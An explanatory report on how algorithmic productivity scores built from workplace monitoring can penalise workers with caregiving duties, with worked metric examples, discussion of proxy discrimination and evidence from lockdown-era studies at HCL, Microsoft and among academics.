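# Algorithmic productivity scoring and workers with caregiving obligations

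## How productivity scores are made and what caregiving does to working time

A productivity score is a number or rank that software computes from work records and that an employer uses to judge a worker. The records come from electronic monitoring, which automatically records work activity, such as which application is open on a screen, how long a phone call lasts or how many parcels pass under a scanner. In 1986, a group of computer scientists was already describing the spread of "computerized performance monitoring and control systems", according to *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), a report from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a US research organisation. Since then, the records have become more detailed and often continuous, and employers have moved scheduling and evaluation onto software that can use them.

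Caregivers are workers with unpaid responsibility for a child or for an ill, disabled or elderly relative. Their caregiving can lower their productivity scores even though it is not an input to the calculation. The worker may have produced less, or may have produced as much as before while the software missed part of it. Or the employer may have agreed to fewer hours without lowering the target. These explanations are easy to confuse because the lower score looks the same in each case.

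### From record to consequence

A hypothetical claims handler at an insurance company works partly from home. Her laptop logs the active application and her keyboard and mouse input, the phone system logs her calls, and the claims database records when she closes each file. This logging is called capture, and what it covers depends heavily on the job. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's science service, distinguishes activity monitoring (computer use, calls, emails, internet use) from time monitoring (hours, entry and exit) and physical monitoring (cameras, sensors, vehicle tracking). Office workers mostly face activity monitoring, while physical monitoring is typical of transport, mining and manufacturing.

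Workplace software can collect data on much more than keystrokes. In *Algorithmic Performance Management in Higher Education*, Heemsbergen, Krebs and colleagues (2024) examined Microsoft's Viva Insights, which draws on a person's use of Teams, calendar, email and Word to give them daily "insights" about time management, contact with colleagues and wellness. Employers can also record the content of phone calls and the tone and pitch of a worker's voice, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

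To turn a log of events into a score, software has to classify the events, most simply with a list of rules. The insurer might count time in the claims database as productive and time on a news site as unproductive, and treat any ten minutes without input as idle. If the claims handler spends those ten minutes on her own phone, talking a colleague through a difficult file, the rule marks her idle. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a system can track only what someone can codify, so part of the work stays invisible.

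The next step is aggregation, in which the software adds up the labelled minutes or closed claims over a day, a month or a quarter, and may divide the total by a figure such as hours logged in. The length of the period matters a lot to workers with irregular weeks, because two weeks away can halve a monthly total but reduce an annual one only slightly.

The total is then compared with a fixed target or with colleagues' totals. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on a survey that asked managers about 15 kinds of tool, including targets and performance leaderboards. A leaderboard has no pass mark, so the claims handler can close as many files as last year and still drop in rank because others closed more.

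Finally, a person or program acts on the result. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) reports that US employers use such data in decisions about schedules, tasks, pay, promotions and discipline. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose case appears in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), met patients with chronic conditions and often needed an interpreter to speak with them. By her account, the clinic tracked the length of her calls and appointments and used performance evaluations to ask why she took so long. She later went on medical leave, and she says the clinic ended her employment afterwards. Her account alone does not establish why she lost the job, but it does show that a count of minutes records little about why an appointment ran long.

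In the OECD's survey of firms in six countries, 23% used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to sanction poor performance. The difference may matter little to a caregiver, who also loses money by missing a bonus. Only about half of the respondents in the European data of Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring, and workers cannot correct a score they don't know exists.

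### Fixed formulas and learned models

Much of this chain needs no artificial intelligence. "Claims closed this month, divided by the monthly target" is a fixed formula that a clerk could check by hand. The OECD notes that the tools in its survey vary in sophistication and do not necessarily use AI. A law about AI therefore covers only some of them.

Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, is used most often at the classification step. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth describes AI tools that track tone and emotion in call-centre conversations, and cameras that detect whether a person at a computer is still looking at the document. Employers can also train models on the records of former staff to estimate who will perform well next year or who is likely to leave. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told ABC News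 that employers now assemble "dossiers" which they can use to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour.

At the end of the scoring process, a manager can ask a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to turn a page of metrics into a draft review. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that scores tend to leave out mentoring, informal leadership and creative work, and that language models make it possible to include peer feedback and the quality of communication in evaluations. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of this proposal.

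The cause of a drop in a caregiver's score is easier to trace with a formula than with a trained model. With a formula, it is possible to find the exact term through which an absence lowered the score. A trained model may learn to treat a pattern, such as a gap in activity every afternoon when schools close, as a sign of weak performance. The gap then serves as a proxy, standing in for a fact that isn't recorded (here, having a young child), even if no one at the company chose it.

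### Volume, ratio and activity metrics

Almost any score, learned or fixed, rests on one or more of these types of measure.

A volume metric counts the work done in a period and often divides that count by a fixed target. If the claims handler must close 200 files a month and closes 180, her score is 90%.

A ratio metric divides work by hours, such as items inspected per hour in a warehouse. The result depends on which hours the employer counts, which might be contracted hours, rostered hours, or only the hours when the worker's scanner was switched on.

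An activity metric measures signs of work, such as keystrokes per minute or the share of the day a chat program shows someone as online. It does not measure what the work produced, so a person who thinks for an hour and then writes one good paragraph scores poorly.

The same month of work can look fine on one of these and poor on another, and for caregivers the gap can be wide.

### Four ways care changes working time

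Caregiving can require a worker to be absent entirely, whether for a morning at the hospital with an elderly father or for months of parental leave. Some approved absence is protected leave, which the law entitles a worker to take without penalty. Absence lowers the score at aggregation because the worker has fewer days on which to close claims. An employer can correct for this by measuring output against available hours, which are scheduled hours minus approved leave. If the employer keeps the full-month target instead, the drop in output is real but the target is wrong.

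Reduced hours have a similar but lasting effect. A claims handler who moves to four days a week will probably close about a fifth fewer files, as she and her employer expected when they signed the new contract. Whether her score falls depends on whether someone entered her new hours in the scoring software. On a leaderboard of raw totals, she drops even if every fixed target was updated correctly.

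Interruptions from caregiving are harder to interpret. A worker who takes a call from a school or looks after a feverish child in the next room does the day's tasks in pieces. She may finish less, because resuming a half-finished task takes time. Or she may finish everything while her activity log shows idle stretches, which lower an activity metric but not a count of closed claims. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of finished work as well as the activity record.

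The last change is in when people work. A worker might stop at three to collect a child and make up the time after the child's bedtime or before the household wakes. Total hours may stay the same, but the score can still fall if the software records only a standard working day or the employer gives credit for being online in core hours.

*A new world of work*, from the EU agency Eurofound, gives evidence that work extends beyond the standard day. It presents first findings from the agency's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. Employees who telework regularly or occasionally were more likely than others to work in their free time to meet the demands of the job, and the pattern was stronger among women who telework regularly. The finding does not isolate care as the reason, and some of this work will be overwork unrelated to caregiving.

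Not every caregiver has all of these options. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that physical tracking of workers through cameras, wearable sensors and GPS is associated with limited flexitime and unsocial hours, whether or not the workplace also uses algorithmic management. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report that activity monitoring is somewhat more common among people who work from home. This suggests that care will more often appear as absence or reduced hours in a warehouse worker's records, and as idle minutes and late-night logins in an office worker's. Both studies describe associations across the whole workforce, so this inference about caregivers is only plausible.

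### How common scoring is

Estimates of how many workers live with such systems range widely, mostly because the surveys put different questions to different people.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | Firm uses at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers: United States 90%; France, Germany, Italy and Spain 79% on average; Japan 40% |
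| OECD | The same managers | Firm uses tools to evaluate workers: United States 90%, the four European countries 35%, Japan 11% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, late 2024 to early 2025 | Digital monitoring of working hours 37%, of calls and emails 12%, of computer use 11%; automated rewards 13%, automated ranking 12%, shifts cancelled over low ratings 7% |
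| Eurofound | Workers in the EU, 2024 | A computer programme monitors their performance to a large or some extent: 17% |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | 1,273 US workers, 2024 | Regular productivity monitoring: 37% |
| American Job Quality Survey, as reported by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth | 18,429 US adults, early 2025 | At least a little electronic monitoring of performance: about 42% |

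The OECD figures are high because they count firms that use at least one of 15 tools, even if that tool only records working time. They do not mean that 90% of American workers receive a score. Surveys of workers probably undercount monitoring, since people cannot report software they have never noticed; in the American Job Quality Survey, 17% of employees were not sure whether their employer monitored them. For Europe, the most relevant figure may be the Joint Research Centre's estimate that 9% of EU workers are under both activity monitoring and algorithmic evaluation, the combination closest to a productivity score for office work. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues did not find clearly worse working conditions in that group than in others, but an average over all workers could easily hide a problem that falls mainly on caregivers.

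### How many workers are caregivers

Caregivers are a large part of any workforce. *Caregiving in the US 2025*, a report by the non-profits AARP and the National Alliance for Caregiving, estimates that about 63 million US adults, nearly one in four, look after an adult or a child with an illness or disability. Roughly seven in ten working-age caregivers also have a job. These figures don't include ordinary parenting. In 2024, about three quarters of mothers and more than nine in ten fathers with children under 18 were in the labour force, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

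Women do more of the caregiving than men. About three in five of the American caregivers in the 2025 estimate are women, and the UN's International Labour Organization calculated in 2018 that women do about three quarters of the world's unpaid care work, a category that includes housework. Men feel the conflict with paid work too. In the Eurofound survey, 82% of men and 85% of women said their working hours fit well or very well with their commitments outside work. Among those with children at home, the shares were 78% and 82%.

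Occupation adds to the imbalance. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report that algorithmic evaluation in the EU is most common among clerical workers, and according to Eurofound, 66% of clerical support workers are women. But it is also frequent among machine operators, who are mostly men, so the jobs where it is common only partly overlap with those held mostly by women.

Because women do more caregiving, a score that caregiving lowers is likely to drop more often for them, which makes discrimination law relevant. In the United States, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification; its nearest counterpart in European and British law is indirect discrimination. An employer whose software holds no data on sex or family can still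 face a disparate impact claim, though whether it succeeds depends on legal tests that vary by jurisdiction.

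## How the choice of metric changes a caregiver's score

An employer can score the same month of work in several reasonable ways, and the choice can change a caregiver's score by 20 percentage points. The following example uses invented figures to show what the formulas imply. It doesn't show how often employers use them.

### One month of work, three scores

Two claims handlers at the same insurer each have 160 scheduled hours in a month. The insurer expects one task an hour, so both have a target of 160 tasks. One works all 160 hours and completes 160 tasks. The other is looking after her father after his recent operation. She takes 32 hours of approved leave, which leaves her 128 available hours, and completes 128 tasks. Her father often interrupts her when she works from home, so some tasks take longer and she finishes them in the evening. The software logs 140 active hours for her.

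| Metric | Caregiver's calculation | Caregiver | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume against the fixed target | 128 ÷ 160 | 80% | 100% |
| Output per available hour | 128 ÷ 128 | 100% | 100% |
| Output per logged hour | 128 ÷ 140 | 91% | 100% |

The fixed target takes 20 points off her score because she was on leave for 20% of the month. To reach 100% she would have had to work 25% faster than her colleague. Dividing by available hours removes the penalty. Lowering her target to 128 when the insurer approved the leave would also remove it, although rules for such adjustments create their own difficulties.

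The 91% is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on what happened in the 12 extra hours. If she worked them, she was slower per hour. An insurer that pays her a salary still got the 128 tasks it could expect from 128 hours, and the extra time came out of her evenings, but an insurer that pays by the logged hour spent about 9% more in wages on each task. If instead a file stayed open on her screen while she helped her father, she was no slower, and the software counted hours she didn't work. The formula gives 91% in every case. It also gives her a reason to hide work, because her score rises to 100% if she reads files on paper with the laptop closed and the log stops at 128 hours.

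Researchers face the same choice of denominator. For example, those who studied an Indian IT company during the pandemic lockdowns measured productivity as output per hour worked.

Because the target is one task per scheduled hour, the volume score splits exactly into three factors:

tasks ÷ scheduled hours = (available ÷ scheduled) × (logged ÷ available) × (tasks ÷ logged)

For the caregiver, this is 0.800 = 0.800 × 1.094 × 0.914. The first factor is the effect of leave, the second is her longer day, and the third is her lower speed per logged hour. The last two cancel out, so leave explains the whole 20-point drop. An activity metric that rewarded only active time would count her longer day in her favour. Her 140 logged hours would give her 109% if the insurer compared them with her available hours, and 88% if it compared them with her scheduled hours.

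Output per available hour can also slightly understate a caregiver's productivity. If everyone must attend 16 hours of meetings and training a month, regardless of leave, the colleague completes his 160 tasks in the remaining 144 hours. At the same speed, the caregiver completes about 124 tasks in the 112 hours left from her 128 available hours, so her output per available hour is 97% of his. Her score is lower because the fixed 16 hours take up a larger share of her available time.

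### Rankings and averaging windows

If the caregiver has nine teammates who took no leave and scored 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110%, she ranks last of ten with 80% on volume, ninth with 91% per logged hour, and joint fifth with 100% per available hour.

A ranking hides the size of the gaps between people's scores, so last place at 89% looks the same as last place at 50%. It also lets one person's leave affect a colleague's outcome. If the insurer puts the lowest-ranked member of each team on an improvement plan, the colleague at 90% avoids it only because the caregiver's target wasn't adjusted for her leave.

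Averaging over a longer period reduces the effect of a single bad month. If she scores 100% in each of the next two months, her quarterly average is 93%. If she does so for the next eleven, her annual average is 98%. Whether this helps her depends on the pass mark. Suppose the insurer pays a bonus to everyone at 95% or above. Under monthly scoring she loses one month's bonus, under quarterly scoring she loses three months' bonus, and under annual scoring she loses nothing. Averaging doesn't help a caregiver who takes 32 hours of leave every month, because she scores 80% over any window.

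The window's start date can matter as much as its length. If all four working days (32 hours) of her leave fall in one month, she scores 80%, but if two fall at the end of one month and two at the start of the next, she scores 90% in both. An insurer that sends a warning to anyone below 85% would warn her only in the first case, although she took the same amount of leave and did the same work in both.

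Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, had a similar fault. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe how it measured a claimant's income over a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and have their benefit cut as a result. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have caught this by checking whether the measured income stayed the same when the period began on a different day. An employer can run the same check on a productivity score by moving the start of the month and seeing whose score changes.

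### What the number is supposed to measure

All three of the caregiver's scores are calculated correctly, but they are useful for different decisions. A manager planning next month's staffing needs to know that she completed 128 tasks and that someone else had to do the other 32. A manager deciding on her pay rise probably wants to know how well she works when she is at work, and the 80% figure is misleading for that.

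Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is, from the measurements people use to estimate it. They argue that many of the harms attributed to unfair software come from a mismatch between the two. Their tests for a mismatch fall under reliability (whether similar inputs give similar results) and validity (whether the number measures what it is supposed to measure). They treat validity as a matter of degree, so a score can be valid enough to use for planning but not for dismissing someone.

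The most relevant test for caregivers is discriminant validity, which checks whether a measurement also tracks something it shouldn't. If volume scores across a company correlate with days of approved leave, they partly measure leave. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the problem with software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted future costs as a proxy for medical need, but costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and made up only 18% of the patients one such model picked. Task counts have the same weakness because they depend on available hours as well as on how well someone works.

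Convergent validity is the extent to which a score agrees with other trusted measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach cite a fifth-grade teacher, Sarah Wysocki, who received a low score from a model based on pupils' test results despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Another teacher, Tim Clifford, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. This suggests the score is unreliable, because a teacher with 26 years of experience is unlikely to change that much. But Jacobs and Wallach add that an unstable score can also reflect a real change, which is plausible for caregivers. A caregiver's score might rise from 80% to 100% because the metric had penalised leave, or because the parent they cared for had recovered and they could concentrate again.

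*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these tests to language models used as judges, so the same questions arise when a manager asks a model to turn metrics into a performance review.

In machine learning, choosing what to measure means choosing the target variable, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, that employers who want software to find "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each version can affect protected groups differently. Employers have to choose a definition anyway, so they can compare these effects before choosing.

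The choice matters most when places are limited. If the insurer gives a bonus to the top five of its ten claims handlers, ranking by volume excludes the caregiver, while ranking by output per available hour ties her for the last bonus. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to calculate how far such selections can vary across several defensible targets when a model ranks people and only a fixed number can receive something. On a healthcare dataset, switching targets could change who was selected more than switching between nearly equally accurate models of one target. *FairTargetSim* (2024), an interactive hiring simulator, often produced major differences in the demographics of selected applicants when a user changed the definition of a good employee. Its data cover gender, age, education and nationality but not caregiving, so the size of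 the effect for caregivers remains an open question.

In practice, few companies seem to make this comparison. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. Staff kept renegotiating what they were trying to predict, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. That was one team working on car loans, but an insurer could easily settle on tasks per month simply because its database already counts them.

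### Why a trained model keeps the penalty

Suppose the insurer replaces its formula with a model trained on the last 100 annual reviews. All 100 people were equally productive per available hour, but managers rated them on volume, so the 20 caregivers received 80 points each and the other 80 people received 100. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match past ratings as closely as possible. A model whose inputs identify the caregivers will therefore predict 80 for them and 100 for everyone else, because training would count equal scores as an error.

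The insurer now deletes sex and parental status from the data, but the activity logs still show a regular mid-afternoon gap for 16 of the 20 caregivers and 8 of the 80 others. For people with the gap, the best prediction is the average of their past ratings, (16 × 80 + 8 × 100) ÷ 24, or about 87. For people without it, the best prediction is about 99. The average caregiver now gets 89 and the average non-caregiver 98.

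Deleting the two fields reduced the penalty from 20 points to about 9, but it also created a 13-point penalty for eight people who have no caring duties and take a late lunch. A second proxy, such as late-night logins or the number of dependants on the company health plan, could help the model identify caregivers more precisely and bring the gap back towards 20 points.

Barocas and Selbst told the commission that when an employer has undervalued a group in the past, software trained on its records will predict that similar people perform less well, because it treats those records as the truth. The pattern can then persist through proxies, which are variables correlated with membership of the group. Evolv, a company that built software to predict which employees would quit, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but dropped the variable because neighbourhoods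 are often racially segregated. Barocas and Selbst said there is no obvious point at which a useful variable becomes too closely correlated with a protected group to use.

Using promotion as the metric can cause the same problem over a longer period. If the insurer rarely promoted anyone within two years of taking leave, a model that predicts promotion will tend to give a lower score to the next person who takes leave.

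An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the error. The insurer would probably test the model on another year's reviews by the same managers, and the model would do well because those reviews contain the same penalty. Passi and Barocas point out that when training and test data share an error, performance figures measure only how well a model predicts the label, not the true outcome.

Changing the label works better than deleting inputs. If the insurer trains the model on output per available hour, all 100 people in the example have a label of 100, and the afternoon gap no longer predicts the label. This case is unusually easy because the insurer knows exactly how the old ratings went wrong. Barocas and Selbst (2014) warn in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that there is often no obvious way to correct records shaped by past discrimination.

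### How a low score reduces later opportunities

Managers can use scores to decide who gets the good shifts, the easy files or the best sales leads, so a low score can lower the next one. Suppose the insurer gives its lowest-ranked claims handler the awkward files, which take 15% longer. The caregiver's father recovers and she works all 160 hours the following month, but she can complete only 139 tasks, which gives her a score of 87%. If her colleagues' scores stay the same, she comes last and gets the awkward files again, and this can continue indefinitely even though the caregiving is over. With these colleagues, any slowdown of more than about 11% is enough to keep her in last place.

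Human Rights Watch (2025) found that gig platforms use customer ratings and performance scores to decide who gets the best jobs. A Michigan worker for the delivery service Shipt said her pay fell sharply immediately after she received two four-star reviews instead of her usual five stars. Recovering from a low score can take weeks.

In *Performance-Support Bias and the Gender Pay Gap among Stockbrokers*, Madden (2012) analysed records from two large American firms that paid experienced brokers entirely by commission, under the same formula for men and women. In 1995, the median woman earned 18% less than the median man at one firm and 20% less at the other. When a broker left for a competitor, managers divided that broker's accounts among those who stayed, and the women's new accounts had generated lower commissions than the men's. The firms replied that they had based the division on each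 broker's commissions from the previous year, and women's had been lower.

To test whether women were weaker sellers, Madden compared each transferred account's 1996 earnings with its 1994 earnings under the departed broker. At one firm, women at least matched the 1994 figure on 47.7% of their accounts and men on 47.3%. At the other, women did so on 66.0% and men on 63.2%. Women did as well as men with comparable accounts, so last year's commissions were a poor measure of selling ability. Madden also notes that a small early-career advantage helps a broker qualify for more support later, so small differences accumulate.

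Madden did this work as an expert witness for women suing the firms, and managers did not assign the accounts at random. The records contain nothing about children or other caring duties. They are good evidence that a neutral commission formula can perpetuate unequal opportunities, but it is an inference that a month of leave could start the same process. Black brokers at Merrill Lynch made a related complaint in a discrimination case. Courthouse News reports that the firm considered brokers' past success when it reassigned accounts, which the brokers said created a "vicious cycle" of low performance.

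### When output really falls

An employer can fairly object that some caregivers produce less, and that a score which hides this is useless. Colleagues may have to pick up the unfinished work. A task count may even understate the problem because it leaves out delays, such as the six-hour wait of a customer who calls at three and hears back at nine. Barocas and Selbst accept a version of this objection, acknowledging that some models disadvantage a group because they are accurate about a trait that matters for the job and is unevenly distributed.

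With the right records, an employer can use the formulas to separate much of this real loss from the other explanations. The three versions of the caregiver's month below each have 128 available hours. In the last, she settles 16 claims by phone and a colleague closes the files under his own login.

| What happened | Tasks finished | Tasks recorded | Volume score | Recorded tasks per available hour | Finished tasks per available hour |
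|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave only | 128 | 128 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave and slower work | 112 | 112 | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Leave and missing records | 128 | 112 | 70% | 88% | 100% |

The volume score combines the effects of leave, slower work and missing records. Dividing recorded tasks by available hours removes the effect of leave, so the 100% in the first row shows that the target was the only problem. The other two rows still look identical, because no calculation on the recorded tasks can recover work that the software missed. To tell them apart, the insurer needs an independent count of finished work, perhaps from checking a sample of files. Dividing recorded tasks by finished tasks then gives the share that the software captured, which is 100% for the slower worker and 88% for the one with missing records.

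Even an accurate count per available hour can understate the performance of a worker who was given worse opportunities. The caregiver who completed 139 awkward files in 160 hours scored 87% although she had not slowed down. If the insurer weights each file by the time such files normally take, her 139 files count as 160 hours of work and her score is 100%. Madden's comparison applies the same principle by measuring brokers against what each account had earned before they received it.

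## Monitoring data and surveys from lockdown home working

When schools and offices closed in March 2020, many parents began working from home with their children nearby while their employers' software kept recording them. Researchers used these records, and surveys from the same months, to compare parents with colleagues who had no children. The most detailed comparison comes from HCL Technologies, an Indian IT services company with more than 150,000 employees. The pattern there resembles that of the hypothetical claims handler, who finished her tasks but took longer over them.

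### How HCL measured hours and output

*Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) uses records of 10,384 employees in HCL's research and development arm from April 2019 to August 2020. Most were young graduates, and about three quarters were men. HCL moved all of them from office campuses to their homes in March 2020.

Sapience, a monitoring program on the employees' work devices, recorded the hours. It counted time as work when an employee was using the keyboard or mouse in an approved program, such as a programming tool. It also counted meetings in the calendar. Someone who sat at a desk for eight hours might have only five on record, because the program left out breaks and browsing unrelated to work.

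A second system tracked output. Each supervisor chose the main measure for a job, such as the number of code segments completed, and set a monthly goal. A segment counted only if it met the company's and the client's standards for errors, speed and functionality. Output was the completed work as a percentage of the goal, so 100 meant the employee had exactly met the goal. Executives confirmed to the researchers that neither the pandemic nor home working led HCL to change the goals.

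Gibbs and colleagues then calculated productivity as output divided by the hours logged that month. A value of 1 means that an employee completed 1% of the monthly goal per hour.

During home working, average logged hours rose from 5.08 to 7.04 per working day. Average output barely changed, from 100.82 to 100.30, and average productivity fell from 1.36 to 1.11. After allowing for differences between employees and teams and for trends over time, the researchers estimated that home working added about 1.6 hours a day and lowered output by half a percentage point and productivity by 0.26, or 19%.

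The study's main explanation is that coordination became harder. HCL bought licences for a second tracking tool, Microsoft's Workplace Analytics, for 914 of the employees. In that group, home working added 4.4 hours to the average week, 4.2 of them outside normal office hours. Employees also spent more time in meetings and had fewer blocks of two hours or more without a meeting, call or email.

### Parents met the same goals in more hours

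Employees with and without children both worked longer days at home than in the office, but the increase was larger for parents. The table gives the estimated change for each group.

| Change during home working | No children | Children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged hours per working day | +1.416 | +1.723 | +0.307 (significant) |
| Output, in percentage points of the goal | −0.528 | −0.467 | +0.061 (not significant) |
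| Productivity | −0.206 | −0.375 | −0.169 (significant) |

Parents' working time rose by about 18 minutes a day more than their colleagues' did. Their output changed by about the same amount as everyone else's, and they met the same goals as before, but their productivity, the ratio of output to hours worked, fell by 0.169 more than their colleagues'. That difference is 12% of the office average of 1.36.

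On a volume metric, parents and non-parents at HCL would have looked almost identical. Output per contracted hour would also have hardly changed, because the contracts stayed the same. Gibbs and colleagues point out that a national statistical office, which works with nominal hours, would have missed the extra time. The measured fall in productivity also depended on which tool logged the hours. Among 888 employees whom both tools covered, productivity fell by about 14% using Sapience hours and by 8 or 9% using Workplace Analytics hours.

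Parents probably spent the extra hours working. Sapience stopped counting time when typing and mouse movement stopped, so a file left open while a parent helped with schoolwork would not have added much. This suggests that parents became less productive per hour, most likely because of interruptions, and worked longer to make up the difference. They were salaried, so HCL did not pay for the extra time.

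Children may still have reduced what parents could produce, even though output held steady. In at least half of the monthly records, output was exactly 100, both before and during home working. Many employees evidently worked until they reached the goal and then stopped, so this measure would not show a change for someone who could once have reached 110 with a few more hours but no longer has those hours to spare.

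Eighteen minutes is less than 5% of a working day of six and a half logged hours, so a typical parent with unchanged output should have lost about 5% on the ratio, not 12%. The 12% estimate is probably larger because it averages each person's monthly ratio, and a month with very few logged hours can produce a very high ratio. In the office period, three quarters of the monthly ratios were 1.27 or lower, but the mean was 1.36. The margin of error is also wide, from about 4% to 21% of the office average. The records are therefore stronger evidence that parents' ratios fell further than they are of the size of the difference.

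### Gender, insurance records and supervisors' ratings

Women's productivity at HCL fell more than men's when employees began working from home, but Gibbs and colleagues do not attribute this to children. Among employees without children, women's output fell by 1.2 percentage points and men's by 0.3, and women's hours rose slightly more than men's. Among employees with children, the difference between women and men was close to zero on all three measures.

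The estimates suggest that the extra effect of children came mainly from fathers. Fathers added about 0.34 hours a day more than childless men, while mothers added only 0.09 hours more than childless women. The gap between those figures is not statistically significant and may be chance, but it fits the researchers' conjecture that Indian women working from home faced greater demands from parents and parents-in-law whether or not they had children. If so, some of the women without children were also losing time to their families.

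The company had no direct record of employees' caregiving duties. The researchers counted an employee as a parent if the company's health insurance covered at least one child aged up to 21, and 39% of employees met this definition. A father whose wife insured the children through her employer therefore appeared childless, and the parent of a university student counted the same as the parent of a toddler. Both errors would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one for people with young children.

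A lower ratio matters more if it affects how managers judge people. HCL did not tie pay directly to any of these measures, but supervisors rated each employee from 1 to 5, and the company used the ratings in promotion decisions. Gibbs and colleagues found that longer hours and higher productivity over the preceding months each predicted a better rating. Output did not significantly predict ratings, partly because they fell again for people who far exceeded their goals.

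Taken at face value, the two associations imply that parents' additional 18 minutes a day would improve a rating by about 0.03 points, while their lower productivity would worsen it by about 0.003. Both effects are tiny. The calculation leaves out parenthood itself, so supervisors may still have treated parents differently. It suggests that the parents at risk were those who could not extend their day. For example, a single mother with a toddler and no help might have both missed the goal and logged fewer hours, which an average across all parents would not show.

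### Steady code counts at Microsoft

At Microsoft, researchers compared the company's engineering records with what engineers said about their own work. For *A Tale of Two Cities*, Ford, Storey and colleagues (2020) sent one survey to 5,000 employees near the company's headquarters in mid-March 2020 and another to 9,000 across the United States in April and May. They received 3,634 complete responses, a response rate of about a quarter. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

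The researchers used the engineering records to count pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. In March and April 2020, developers opened 4.4% more pull requests per person than in the same months of 2019, and closed 4.0% more. Separate counts for North America, Asia and Europe showed no clear drop either.

The engineers' own accounts varied much more. In the first survey, 38% said they were less productive than in the office and 30% said they were more productive. In the second, 32% said they were less productive and 37% said they were more productive.

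Having a child was a poor predictor of who struggled, because parents' results varied with their access to childcare. Among parents who had difficulty with childcare, 40% reported a drop in productivity, compared with 20% of parents who had no difficulty and 30% of engineers without children. Some of the most contented people in the survey were parents who could see their children at lunch. A comparison of all parents with all non-parents would have grouped them with colleagues who had a bored child in the room.

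Lack of childcare affected only 27% of respondents, but 58% of those people called it a major issue, the highest share for any of the 20 challenges in the survey. Lack of childcare hurt productivity most when combined with a shortage of time. Respondents who named both as major issues were 34 percentage points less likely to say that their productivity had held steady or risen.

The pull request counts can't show whether the struggling parents were wrong about their own work. The surveys were anonymous and the counts covered the whole company, so nobody could check whether the engineers without childcare opened fewer pull requests. A fall among them could easily be hidden in an average that included many people who were doing well. Ford and colleagues make the same point about company-level figures.

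Like other volume metrics, pull request counts do not measure hours worked, so an engineer who kept up by working after the children were asleep looks the same as one who finished by five. They also leave out time spent mentoring newcomers or informally reviewing colleagues' work, tasks that an overstretched parent might well drop first. In self-reports, people who feel constantly interrupted may underestimate what they got done.

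### Scientists with young children

Universities judge academic scientists heavily on their number of publications, and in this respect they resemble other scored workers. They also have unusual freedom to decide when to do their research, so it is the part of the job they can most easily put off when a nursery closes.

*Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the first large surveys, sent out on 13 April 2020. The survey received full responses from 4,535 heads of research groups and other faculty in the United States and Europe. Their average working week had shrunk from 61 hours to 54, and their research time had fallen by 24%.

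Having a child aged five or under made the largest difference of any personal characteristic. With other factors held constant, scientists with a child that young lost about 17 percentage points more of their research time than others. Women lost about 5 points more than men, and people with more than one dependant lost a further 3. An earlier version, *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020), put the figure for young children at 15.8 points and described it as similar to the losses that scientists in laboratory-based fields reported. Whether a scientist's workplace had closed made almost no difference once other factors were held constant.

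Myers and colleagues also asked the scientists to predict their publications for 2020 and 2021. After adjustment for existing trends, the scientists expected on average 13% fewer because of the pandemic. The personal characteristics that best predicted a larger expected loss all concerned dependants. Women with a child aged 6 to 11 expected a further 6.6% loss, but men with children of that age did not. Because these are forecasts made in the worst weeks of the lockdown, they should carry much less weight than later counts of actual papers.

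A few weeks later, Deryugina, Shurchkov and Stearns (2021) surveyed researchers around the world for *COVID-19 Disruptions Disproportionately Affect Female Academics* and analysed 19,905 of the 27,991 responses. They asked how many hours of a typical workday people spent on research, other duties, childcare, housework and sleep, before and after the disruption began.

Men without children lost 25 minutes of research a day, and childless women did not differ significantly from them. Fathers lost roughly 55 minutes, about half an hour more than childless men, and mothers lost roughly 85 minutes, about an hour more than childless men. The losses were largest when the youngest child was under seven, and having a second or third child made no significant difference.

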